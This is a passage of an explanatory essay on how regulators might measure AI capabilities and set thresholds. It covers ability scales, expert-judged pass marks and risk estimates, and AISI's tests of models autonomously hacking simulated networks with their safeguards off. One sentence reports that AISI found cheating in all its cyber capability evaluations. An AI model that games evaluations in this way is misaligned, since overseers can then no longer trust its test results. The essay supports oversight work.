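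The hidden-failure theorem seems to rule out a worst-case guarantee, so it matters a great deal whether a regulator could check the smoothness assumption behind this one. Chojecki proves smoothness for one composite score, but his proof shows only that the scoring formula turns small changes in results into small changes in score. He doesn't test whether any agent behaves similarly in similar situations. His distance between two sets of tests also includes the difference between the agent's results on them, so a tester can't know that an untried set is close to a tried one without already knowing how the agent performs on it.

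Testing for smoothness also has this limit, because comparing neighbouring cases may reveal a sudden jump, like the block of 1,001 failures, but cannot rule one out. The reason to expect smoothness has to come from something other than testing. For brakes it comes from physics, which explains why a car's stopping distance at 51 miles per hour is close to its stopping distance at 50. Regulators have no comparably dependable theory of how an AI agent's behaviour changes when someone rewords an instruction.

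Assumptions about the environment can be easier to check. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) analyses tests of dangerous multi-step tasks in which the tester starts the agent from a prepared position at each step. It takes a published record in which AI models failed all ten runs at each of four steps, and estimates an upper limit on the probability that such a model would complete the whole task if allowed to keep trying. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the record supports a limit of 1%, with 97.5% confidence, for up to 185 attempts at individual steps. If the agent keeps its progress when it fails, the record supports that limit for only 10 attempts.

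The difference arises because 40 failures are still compatible with a success rate of nearly 9% at every step. At that rate, four successes in a row would happen about once in 16,600 tries, but four successes spread over a few dozen attempts would not be unusual. A regulator could find out which case applies, for example by asking whether a company locks an intruder out after a failed step. It would have more trouble confirming the other assumption behind these figures, that the agent does no better from positions it reaches by itself than from the prepared ones. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues point out that the test doesn't check this.

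### When nobody knows the full set of environments

Wu and colleagues state openly that their guarantees also assume the tester knows the whole task family. For average performance, that means knowing every environment and the exact mix of cases in each. They leave for later work task families that are only partly specified or that the tester has to learn. Regulators usually face such families, particularly with a general-purpose agent whose users keep finding new uses for it.

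Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the example of a self-driving car that meets little snow in testing and then goes to a customer who drives only in snowy country. If one test in 1,000 involves snow, it takes about 3,000 tests to have a 95% chance of meeting any. If one car never fails and another fails whenever it snows, then by Srivastava's formula any method of estimating this customer's risk after 500 tests must have an expected error of at least 15 percentage points for one car or the other. Testers who think of snow can deliberately test in it, but they can't do the same for conditions nobody has thought of.

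Statistics can account for part of this uncertainty. *New Report*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, separates two meanings of a test score. "Benchmark accuracy" is performance on a fixed set of questions, and "generalized accuracy" is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy has a wider uncertainty interval because the tester may have drawn easy questions by chance. Some pairs of AI models differ clearly on the fixed set but not on the wider population.

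A regulator normally wants the second figure, because a licensed agent will have to answer questions that were not on the test. But the wider interval allows only for chance in which questions were drawn from that population. If the agent's users ask for something of a different kind, the interval does not apply, however many questions the tester used.

The 26,700 tests in the earlier example would therefore support a claim about those 20 environments only. Wu and colleagues recommend that anyone who certifies a capability state their assumptions about the task family. A regulator could go further and limit permission to the tested environments, so that a car tested on 20 types of road may drive only on those. The car or its supervisor would then have to recognise when it has reached a different type of road, and the regulator would need to test that ability too.

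## Dividing ability into scales and setting the pass mark

Allowing a car to drive only on the 20 types of road in its test would be restrictive, and a similar limit on a general-purpose agent might make it useless. To allow more, a regulator has to predict how an agent will do on tasks it has not tried. Psychologists who design exams face the same problem, and they approach it by estimating the ability behind a score. One overall figure predicts poorly for an agent that reasons well but sees badly, so Lea's worry about splitting intelligence into sub-abilities applies here too.

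### Difficulty and ability

Item response theory, the statistical method behind many large exams, gives each task a difficulty and each test-taker an ability on the same scale. Its simplest version uses a logistic (S-shaped) curve:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ability − difficulty)))

A driving agent with an ability of 2 has a 73% chance of completing a manoeuvre of difficulty 1, a 50% chance at difficulty 2 and a 12% chance at difficulty 4. The same agent would score about 62% on a test split evenly between difficulties 1 and 2, but about 31% on one split evenly between 2 and 4. A tester who knows the difficulties can work backwards from either score to an ability of 2, and then predict results on manoeuvres that were not in the test. For the agent to have a 95% chance of completing a manoeuvre, the difficulty must be about 2.9 points below its ability.

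The formula uses only the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged. A rule that requires "an ability of 2" therefore means nothing until the regulator publishes the tasks that fix the scale.

*Exploring AI Safety in Degrees* (Burden and Hernández-Orallo, 2020) uses an agent characteristic curve, which plots an agent's success rate against task difficulty. It defines capability as the area under the curve and generality as the curve's steepness. Suppose there are eight difficulty levels. A steady agent completes every task at levels 1 to 4 and none above, while an erratic agent completes half the tasks at every level. Both succeed half the time and have a capability of 4, but the steady agent has the steeper curve. A regulator could permit the steady agent to do tasks up to level 4, but the erratic agent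 is not reliable at any level. If the tester added eight more levels that neither agent could manage, both overall success rates would drop to 25%, but both capabilities would still be 4.

Burden and Hernández-Orallo illustrate this with an agent that has to reach a goal on a grid within a fixed number of steps. They define difficulty as the chance that an agent moving at random would fail. An agent that succeeds only when the goal is nearby is general but not very capable. An agent trained mostly on goals in the upper half of the grid would miss easy goals in the lower half. This weakness would show up as a shallow curve, though an average could hide it. The curve does not identify which easy tasks the agent fails, however. Burden and Hernández-Orallo also accept that their measure of generality doesn't capture success across very different kinds of task, so a regulator would need several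 scales to measure that.

### Rating tasks by what they demand

Testers normally estimate difficulty from how test-takers perform. This works for people, whose abilities change slowly as a population, but companies replace AI models every few months, and each new group of models can shift the scale. Statistical methods that look for separate abilities also miss any ability that all current models have or all lack, because it explains none of the differences between them. According to the ADeLe Team, a research group that offers an alternative, one such analysis of language models (the type of AI behind chatbots) found three underlying abilities, another found one, and a third found two, so it would be hard for a regulator to base a rule on such a list.

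The group instead rates the tasks. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) sets out 18 scales of demand. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover fields of knowledge, and the other two measure how unusual a task is and how long a person would need for it. Each scale runs from 0, for a task that doesn't need the ability, to "5+", with a description and three examples for each level. In one well-known puzzle, Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away, and the test-taker has to say where Sally will look for it. The puzzle might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A nineteenth number is for how hard it is to guess the answer.

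GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks (published sets of test questions). On a sample, its ratings agreed well with those five people settled on (0.86 on average, where 1 is perfect agreement). Zhou and colleagues then gave the questions to 15 language models. They defined a model's ability on each scale as the level at which it succeeds half the time, using only questions that place no higher demand on any other scale. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B scored 4.3 for knowledge of the natural sciences. It answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. A tester could lower that figure to below 40% by repeating the hardest questions many times, but the model's ability score would still be 4.3.

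To test whether the ratings predict success, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple statistical program for each model on the 19 numbers. They measured each program's predictions by AUROC, the chance that a question the model gets right has a higher predicted probability of success than one it gets wrong. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. They also measured calibration error, the average gap between the predicted chance of success and the actual success rate.

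| Questions to predict | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.01 |
| Questions from tasks left out of training | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| Questions from benchmarks left out of training | 0.75 | 0.04 |

On familiar tasks this method did as well as a language model trained on the full text of the questions, and on new tasks it did better. In the last row, which is closest to a regulator's situation, the program put a success and a failure in the wrong order about one time in four, but its probabilities were off by only about four percentage points on average. A regulator could therefore use the method to estimate how often an agent will fail at a new kind of work, but should rely on it less to predict the result of a particular job. The predictions worsened most for reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Zhou and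 colleagues attribute this partly to a shortage of very hard questions. Reasoning models included the strongest of the 15 models, so the method was least dependable for the kind of system that a capability threshold is meant to catch.

*Nature* published a version of the study in April 2026. Microsoft's *ADeLe* gives its accuracy on new tasks as about 88%. That figure appears to be GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88 on familiar tasks, which is not the share of predictions that turn out right.

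Another problem for licensing is which entity the profiles describe. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) warns that such profiles describe models by themselves, while the products people use add memory, planning software and tools. The benchmarks also contain little long-term planning or tool use. A regulator would also have to keep the same rater. If OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o and another model rated the same questions half a level higher, every measured ability would change, much as the stiffness of the dummy's neck changed the crash results in the Chrysler case.

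### The OECD's five levels

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) relied more on expert judgement. In June 2025 it published a trial version of its AI Capability Indicators, which cover nine domains. Three concern seeing and moving: vision, the handling of objects, and robotic intelligence. The other six are language, creativity, problem solving, social interaction, learning and remembering, and metacognition (keeping track of one's own thinking), which the OECD groups with critical thinking. Each domain has five levels. Level 1 covers problems that AI has already solved, and level 5 matches every aspect of the human ability. On the vision scale, for example, a level 1 system does a single task in tightly controlled conditions, lane following is at level 2, and a level 5 system copes with any scene a person could.

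The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* describes how a core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts developed the scales, which another 25 researchers reviewed in late 2024. The experts used test results where they had them and judgement where they did not, as was often the case for creativity and social interaction. Even for vision, where tests are plentiful, the rating took some interpretation. The experts classified 120 applications and found half at level 2, many at levels 1 and 3, and three at level 4. They also gathered opinions on 32 component skills from the research literature, a survey of computer scientists and ChatGPT. They judged level 3 to be the highest level with robust performance.

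Overall, the OECD put current AI between levels 2 and 3. The experts had fixed these ratings in November 2024, seven months before publication. The language rating describes models that struggle with reasoning, and the metacognition rating refers to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. By March 2025 Zhou and colleagues had reported clear gains in logical and quantitative reasoning from newer models such as OpenAI's o1, and the 2024 description is now badly out of date. The OECD planned its first update for the start of 2026. In mid-2026 its project page, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, featured a new measure of how exposed occupations are to AI, but no revised ratings.

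The levels refer to human abilities, which change little, so they should outlast the ratings. A regulator could write a level into a rule and commission a new rating for each product. The ADeLe Team prefers its own method because it uses actual test results, but grants that the OECD's is simpler and useful to policymakers. Expert rating can also cover robots and social skills, for which few good tests exist.

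### Unequal steps

Arithmetic on levels numbered 1 to 5, such as averaging, may not be valid, because the levels only put performances in order. Nothing in the OECD's descriptions makes the step from 1 to 2 the same size as the step from 4 to 5. Suppose one system has level 1 in vision and level 5 in language, while another has level 2 in vision and level 3 in language. The first system has the higher average, 3 compared with 2.5. But if someone renumbered the levels 1, 4, 6, 7 and 8 because the early steps matter more in practice, the averages would be 4.5 and 5, and the second system would be ahead.

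The same level can also describe very different systems. The OECD placed both ChatGPT and Sony's robot dog Aibo at level 2 for social interaction, so a rule that allowed level 2 systems into a care home would allow both. ChatGPT had a strong social memory but no body, while Aibo had a body and some basic social perception but solved social problems less well.

Steps on the logistic scale have a more definite meaning, because each point of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7. But they don't add equal amounts to the chance of success. Moving from level with a task to one point above it raises an agent's chance from 50% to 73%, while moving from two points above to three raises it from 88% to 95%. Harm need not rise in step with either the odds or the chance of success. Zhou and colleagues describe the abilities they measure as lying on a ratio scale, on which 4 would be twice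 as much as 2. Good predictions show that their levels are in a useful order, but don't show that one model has twice another's ability.

A regulator can set a pass mark as long as the levels are in order. It can require at least level 3 in vision, for example, without knowing how much better level 3 is than level 2. To average several abilities, or to let a strength in one make up for a weakness in another, it also needs to know how far apart the levels are. It is usually safer to set a separate minimum for each ability that matters.

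### Whether a test measures what it names

A test has construct validity if its score is good evidence about the ability it is supposed to measure. For example, a written exam on road signs may partly measure reading, so a good driver who reads slowly could fail it. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) looked for problems like this in language-model benchmarks. Twenty-nine experts reviewed 445 papers from six leading conferences, each of which introduced a benchmark.

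About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but the reviewers considered nearly half of those definitions contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. At least 27% relied partly on easily obtained questions, which can subtly distort results. For example, a maths exam that bans calculators uses numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a good score on its questions would not predict how a model handles large numbers. Only 16% of papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and only 53% offered any evidence that the benchmark was valid.

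These percentages depend on reviewers' judgement, and agreement between two reviewers reading the same paper was moderate (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The papers were also academic work, and a regulator could commission something better. But their failings matter to a regulator tempted to adopt an existing benchmark because it is widely used.

The ADeLe Team also used the demand scales to check whether 14 benchmarks measured the abilities they claimed to. It counted an ability as measured only if the benchmark's questions covered a good range of demand for it. The overlap between claimed and measured abilities was 40% for the best benchmark and zero for nine of them. Several tests of reasoning about time had too narrow a range of difficulty, and a civil service exam presented as a test of logic also required a good deal of knowledge. The zeros depend on a strict criterion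 and on GPT-4o's ratings, so they don't prove the nine benchmarks worthless, but they suggest that a regulator should not rely on a benchmark's name to judge what it measures. Microsoft notes that the same model can score above 90% on one "reasoning" test and below 15% on a harder one.

Bean and colleagues recommend defining the ability precisely, testing its parts separately, and checking for unrelated skills that affect the score. If a test requires answers in an awkward format, the tester can separately measure how well the agent handles that format. The most relevant evidence for a licence would be whether agents with higher scores later cause fewer accidents, which a regulator can find out only after some agents are in use.

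### Asking judges for a pass mark

Even a valid test needs a pass mark. Licensing bodies in medicine and other professions often set one using a method that William Angoff, an American psychologist, described in 1971. A panel of experienced practitioners imagines a candidate who only just deserves a licence, and each panellist estimates the chance that this candidate would get each question right. The sum of a panellist's estimates is the score that panellist expects from the candidate, and the average of these scores across the panel becomes the pass mark.

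Suppose three judges use the method for robots that carry medicines around a hospital:

| Task | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for a lift to empty | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Give way to a trolley | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Go round a wet floor | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| Find another route when a corridor closes | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| Stop and call for help when a patient collapses | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
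| Expected score | 3.50 | 2.90 | 4.00 |

The average is 3.47, so a robot has to complete four of the five tasks. On a longer test with the same mix of tasks, the pass mark would be about 69%, although the three judges would have chosen 70%, 58% and 80%. Panels often discuss their differences, look at how real candidates performed and revise their estimates. This tends to bring the estimates closer together, but another panel might still settle on a different mark.

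The method shows the reasoning behind a pass mark and lets people argue about each estimate. But a robot could ignore the collapsed patient and still pass the test through its scores on the other four tasks. A regulator could prevent this by requiring robots to pass that task, much as one serious fault is enough to fail a British driving test.

Judges will find it harder to picture a borderline robot than a borderline nurse, because hardly anyone has long experience of borderline robots, while experienced nurses have met many borderline nurses. The judges may assume that a robot clever enough to find another route will also give way to a trolley. Zhou and colleagues point out that language models can solve very hard mathematical problems and still fail at some basic arithmetic, so how easy a person finds a task is an unreliable guide to how easy an AI will find it. A regulator could avoid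 imagining a borderline candidate by requiring the average performance of human staff, or by fixing a target before a trial, as regulators of medical devices often do. With either method, someone must still decide how good is good enough.

### From benchmark scores to estimates of risk

To set a capability threshold, experts have to judge how much harm a system with a given score could help someone do. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, asked experts to do this using Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles. They chose five puzzles that had taken the fastest human teams between 7 minutes and five and a half hours. Their scenario was a criminal group attacking a large American company, and they focused on the step of creating and installing malware. Professional forecasters had estimated that the group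 had a 25% chance of completing this step without AI. For each puzzle, the experts estimated the group's chance if it had a language model that could solve that puzzle but nothing harder.

Of the 20 experts invited, 11 agreed to take part and seven answered throughout. Murray and colleagues excluded two of those seven for misreading the question. The experts worked in two groups and had 15 minutes per puzzle, including a discussion before their final estimates. On average, they thought that the models of the time raised the chance to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest puzzles would raise it to 40–65%.

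The groups agreed about easy puzzles but not about hard ones. For the 7-minute puzzle, every final estimate was between 25.5% and 30%. For one that had taken 244 minutes, they were 60%, 55% and 60% in Group A and 33% and 33% in Group B. Group A argued that many criminals have limited skills, so a model this good would help them a lot. Group B replied that real malware work is messier than isolated puzzles and that few criminals know how to use a model well. Discussion seems to have drawn people towards their own group's view, since one member of Group A went from 40% to 55% after hearing the others. If a regulator restricted any model that raised the chance to 50% or more, a model that could solve the 244-minute puzzle would be restricted under Group A's estimates but not under Group B's.

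Five to seven people in a two-hour workshop cannot establish how much experts in general disagree. But a better benchmark score would not have settled this dispute, because both groups were looking at the same puzzles. Some of the disagreement arose because the question left out details. The experts asked how well the company defended itself, how long the criminals had, and whether the model could solve the puzzle every time or only once. A regulator would have to specify these details of the environment and test conditions before asking anyone for an estimate. The difficulty scale was also doubtful. One expert gave a lower estimate for a 123-minute puzzle than for a 42-minute one because the longer puzzle, in their view, was more tedious and needed less creativity.

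Extending this to a whole attack takes a lot of expert time. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes models with tens of parameters, each of which needs estimates at five levels of capability. With 30 parameters and two rounds, each expert would give 300 estimates. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) worried about the cost and about how few people understand both AI and the relevant hazard. They saw promise in using language models to simulate the experts, because some studies have found that simulated estimates correlate closely with human ones. However, *Scalable Delphi* (2026) cites another study that found only a moderate correlation. Even if the models imitated Groups A and B perfectly, the regulator would still have two different answers.

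In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about the risk that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimated the risk at 0.3%, or 1.5% if language models reached several capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Such an estimate is more useful for setting a threshold than a test score alone because it connects the score to a harm. It is still an opinion about an event too rare to check against experience, but forecasts of related results can be checked. The institute has also asked 77 forecasters and specialists to predict the outcome of a laboratory trial of AI help for novices, and a regulator could give more weight to those who did well.

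If the median expert is right, models with those capabilities would add at least 1,200 expected deaths a year (1.2% of 100,000). A regulator still has to decide whether to go by the median expert or the more worried ones, and whether the benefits of such models justify the risk.

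## Tests in simulated networks and on timed tasks

Murray and colleagues ranked their hacking puzzles by how long the fastest human teams took to solve them. AISI, the UK institute that tests leading AI models before and after their release, has built a scale on the same idea. It has also built simulated company networks, known as cyber ranges, to test whether a model can carry out an entire attack. AISI does research and doesn't license anything, but a regulator that wanted a capability threshold for hacking would need figures much like the ones AISI publishes.

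### Task length as a scale

AISI's "narrow" cyber suite has 96 tasks, each requiring a model to find and exploit a weakness in a small, self-contained system. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the 70 tasks that the institute uses for comparisons over time. Of these 70, 18 suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 suit an apprentice, 19 suit a practitioner, and 8 suit an expert with at least ten years' experience.

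Four levels are too coarse to show a trend, so AISI also rates each task by the time an expert would need to complete it. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, experts have been timed working through more than a third of the tasks. For the rest, AISI relies on experts' estimates, which could be too high or too low.

AISI then fits an S-shaped curve to each model's results, as in item response theory, using task length as the measure of difficulty. Suppose a model's odds of success halve each time task length doubles. If its odds are 4 to 1 on tasks that take an expert 15 minutes, it completes 80% of those tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. Its 80% time horizon is therefore 15 minutes, and its 50% time horizon is one hour.

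The right success rate for a regulator to use depends on the rule. A company that relies on a system to find its security flaws may want much better than 80%. A criminal who can easily try again might accept 20%, since ten independent attempts would give an 89% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not fully independent, because a model that misunderstands a task will probably misunderstand it again. AISI's 80% is a reasonable convention for tracking progress, but it doesn't obviously suit a rule for either case.

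AISI words its individual results carefully. For example, it estimated that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take experts 16 minutes. The estimate applies to AISI's own setup, with 2.5 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per task, and to tasks that resemble those in the suite. It includes nearly everything a standard needs, but it doesn't set a pass mark.

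In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate for the period since late 2024 was 4.7 months. The horizon would grow by a factor of about 2.8 in a year at the first rate and about 5.9 at the second. If the best models could do two-hour tasks today and a regulator planned to restrict them at 16 hours, it would have two years to prepare at the first rate and 14 months at the second.

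Leaving out any one model keeps the estimated doubling time close to 4.7 months, between 4.1 and 5.0. The tasks are a bigger concern, because only six take an expert eight hours or longer and AISI has few human timings for those. If every task time in the suite were double its true value, the horizons would also be doubled, but the doubling time would stay the same. If only the longest tasks' times were too high, progress would look faster than it is.

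METR, a research non-profit, measures time horizons for software engineering. AISI calculates from METR's results that these horizons have doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every 4 months if Claude Mythos Preview is included. The similar rates on different tasks are mildly reassuring, although hacking and programming draw on related skills and both scales depend on how long tasks take people. A regulator also can't tell from a horizon which tasks a model will fail, because AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly. METR (2026) suggests in a note that comparisons with people help in generalising to new tasks, but that many of these comparisons stop being useful once models get very good.

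### When models solve nearly everything

AISI's suite had reached that point by May 2026. Claude Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and on the sixth too once AISI removed the limit on tokens. (Some successes may not be genuine, since AISI has found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.)

The 80% horizon is the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 80%, and these models' success rates had hardly begun to fall. Suppose a model succeeds at 98% of ten-hour tasks. If its odds of success halve each time the task length doubles, its horizon is about 122 hours. If they fall to a quarter with each doubling, its horizon is 35 hours. The longest task in the suite took 12 hours, so the results could not show which estimate was right.

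AISI kept the cap of 2.5 million tokens, even though it knew the cap understates what models can do, because success rates without it were too high to calculate a horizon. With the cap, the results partly measure how efficiently models use tokens.

A test that the best models always pass can still be useful to a regulator. If a rule applies to any model that can do eight-hour tasks, it applies whether the model's time horizon is 35 hours or 122. But the regulator can no longer use the test to see when models are approaching the next threshold, or to tell a model just above the current threshold from one far above it.

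Test makers can write harder tasks, but doing so changes the environment. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. On a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, it scored 39%, according to *GPT-6 Astra*, an article by the software company noze. The newer flaws may be harder to exploit, or the model may have learned about the old ones in training. Regulators have little time to resolve this. Constantin's *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (2026) described models outpacing the benchmarks in July, a few weeks before a US deadline for new testing standards.

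### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

To attack a company, a model must link many tasks and recover when something goes wrong, which separate puzzles don't test. AISI's range The Last Ones simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. A model starts with access to the network, receives no human help, and may use up to 100 million tokens. Cooling Tower simulates an industrial control system, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

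AISI deliberately left a vulnerable route through its early ranges. These ranges have no active defenders, and setting off alarms carries no penalty. The table shows how many runs succeeded completely, including runs on Zero Energy, a harder range that AISI first used in late 2026.

| Range | Model | Complete successes |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 |
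| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They recorded how far the model got in each run as well as whether it finished. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models (CAISI, 2026). One of the ten runs reached step 32, so the other nine must have averaged about 15.

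Kimi K3 completed about half the steps on average, but it completed all of them in one of its ten runs. A regulator who saw only the average could miss this. If its true success rate is one in ten, someone who ran it ten times on this network would have about a 65% chance of at least one complete success. The step count also doesn't show why the other runs failed. AISI points out that a model may stall because it can't do the next step or because it can't sustain a long plan.

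CAISI judged that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if somebody directs it to and gives it initial access. It didn't extend this judgment to companies with active defenders.

### Zero Energy

On the earlier ranges, a model only had to find a route left for it. Real companies don't leave one on purpose, so AISI didn't plant one in Zero Energy, the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a network whose designers had worked out how an attacker might approach it and had its security design reviewed. AISI took five months to design, build and secure the range. According to Constantin, it worked with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

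AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November 2026. The model's 12 successful runs took a median of 15.4 hours and cost a median of $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. An unrelated technical fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run, which news reports led with, took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost $50.

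GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) calls it the control model, and its failure makes it unlikely that the range was easy. The failure is weaker evidence about Sol's limits. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that AISI accepts Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. A regulator therefore could not use these runs to certify that Sol is below the threshold.

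AISI switched off the safeguards that normally limit the models' help with hacking. That makes sense for a capability threshold, which concerns what a model could do if its safeguards failed. But the result doesn't support a claim about the public version. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and reserves a more permissive version for approved security users. A regulator would have to measure separately how well those safeguards and approvals work.

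Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team. A real team might have noticed the intrusion and stopped it during the 15 hours of a typical run, so the test can't show that the model would stay hidden or do lasting damage on a live network.

A setup mistake also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no login details, but they started roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a foothold. The result is therefore evidence about taking over a network from within, and does not show whether the models could have broken in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately.

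Other differences from a real company's network could make the test easier or harder. The range is smaller than most company networks and has no cloud systems or real users, so there are fewer ways to break in but also less to navigate. The models also had no internet access.

A regulator could fairly claim that a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, with its safeguards off and some initial access, can reliably take over one small, carefully designed but unwatched network, typically for less than $200. That is much narrower than claiming "AI can hack any company", though still alarming. AISI regards the result as a lower bound on the models' ability, and the test does not indicate an upper bound.

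OpenAI's safety framework has a "Critical" threshold for hacking. One way for a model to reach it is to devise and carry out novel attacks "against hardened targets" when given only a general goal. AISI says its results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models have reached this threshold.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from Irregular, a company that also tests models' hacking ability, concluded that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but found no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". Both testers may be right about their own targets, because much depends on what counts as hardened. GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol 94% in Irregular's network simulations, but on Zero Energy one model succeeded in every completed run and the other never did. A rule that depended on the word "hardened" would need to specify the target at least as exactly as the Chrysler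 court wanted the crash dummy specified.

### Choosing a computing budget

AISI's later *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the 2.5-million-token cap to 50 million lifted the 80% time horizon of the best models tested from about 2 hours to about 14. Unless AISI had added longer tasks since May, 14 hours is longer than any task in its suite. If a regulator had set a threshold at eight hours, the same models would have been under it with the smaller cap and over it with the larger one.

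The token budget also affects the apparent speed of progress, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A difference of that size would shorten a doubling time of four months to two and a half.

A cap on tokens effectively limits the length of task an AI agent can complete. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on one that takes an hour, and billions on one that takes a week. No model that AISI tested completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes an earlier study with Irregular in which about 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate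 by about the same amount.

Extra computing improves results on some tasks but not others. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and cybersecurity. Describing this line of work, AISI reports gains of about 25% on software tasks when the budget rose from 1 million tokens to 10 million, but none on a health benchmark, where every model levelled off within its usual budget. AISI thinks more computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running its code.

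The number of tokens doesn't fully describe the test condition, either. A tester could spend 50 million tokens on one long run or on twenty runs of 2.5 million. One long run gives the agent room to fix its mistakes, while twenty short ones give it more chances to get lucky. The software around the model can also affect the result. AISI gave its agents a tool that compressed their record of earlier work so they could keep track of a long run, and AISI couldn't say exactly how much of the improvement came from the models and how much from the software.

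A small fixed token budget may be enough for comparing models. AISI compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two models that anyone can download, with older models to see which ones they most resembled in hacking ability. It found the same matches with 2.5 million tokens per task as with 50 million.

A capability threshold needs to specify a token budget that a plausible attacker could afford. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by raising the budget until a model stops solving harder tasks. This is sensible where performance levels off, but on AISI's ranges performance was probably still improving at 100 million tokens. In that case, the regulator has to decide how much money to assume an attacker can spend.

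A regulator could set the limit on a test run in dollars instead of tokens. At the prices AISI used in July 2026, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker with $85 could buy around 7 billion tokens from DeepSeek. A dollar limit is closer to what the regulator cares about than a token limit, but the same amount buys more computing as prices fall, so old results go out of date.

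Irregular has proposed measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If one of ten $85 runs succeeded, the cost per success would be $850. As the budget per run grows, this figure should fall at first because more runs succeed, then rise because the extra tokens go to runs that would fail anyway. An attacker who knew which budget gave the lowest cost per success would choose it, so that lowest cost is a good figure for a regulator to ask for.

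A regulator can afford large token budgets, at least on the narrow tasks. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* describes a full evaluation as five runs on each of 107 tasks, with 50 million tokens per run. AISI's runs at that limit had cost about $10 on average, so 535 of them would cost roughly $5,400. The same paper found that 20 runs cut off at 1 million tokens could distinguish successive generations of models. But it also found that it is hard to predict which tasks a new model will solve for the first time, and those tasks matter most for a capability threshold.

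### Which version the rule should name

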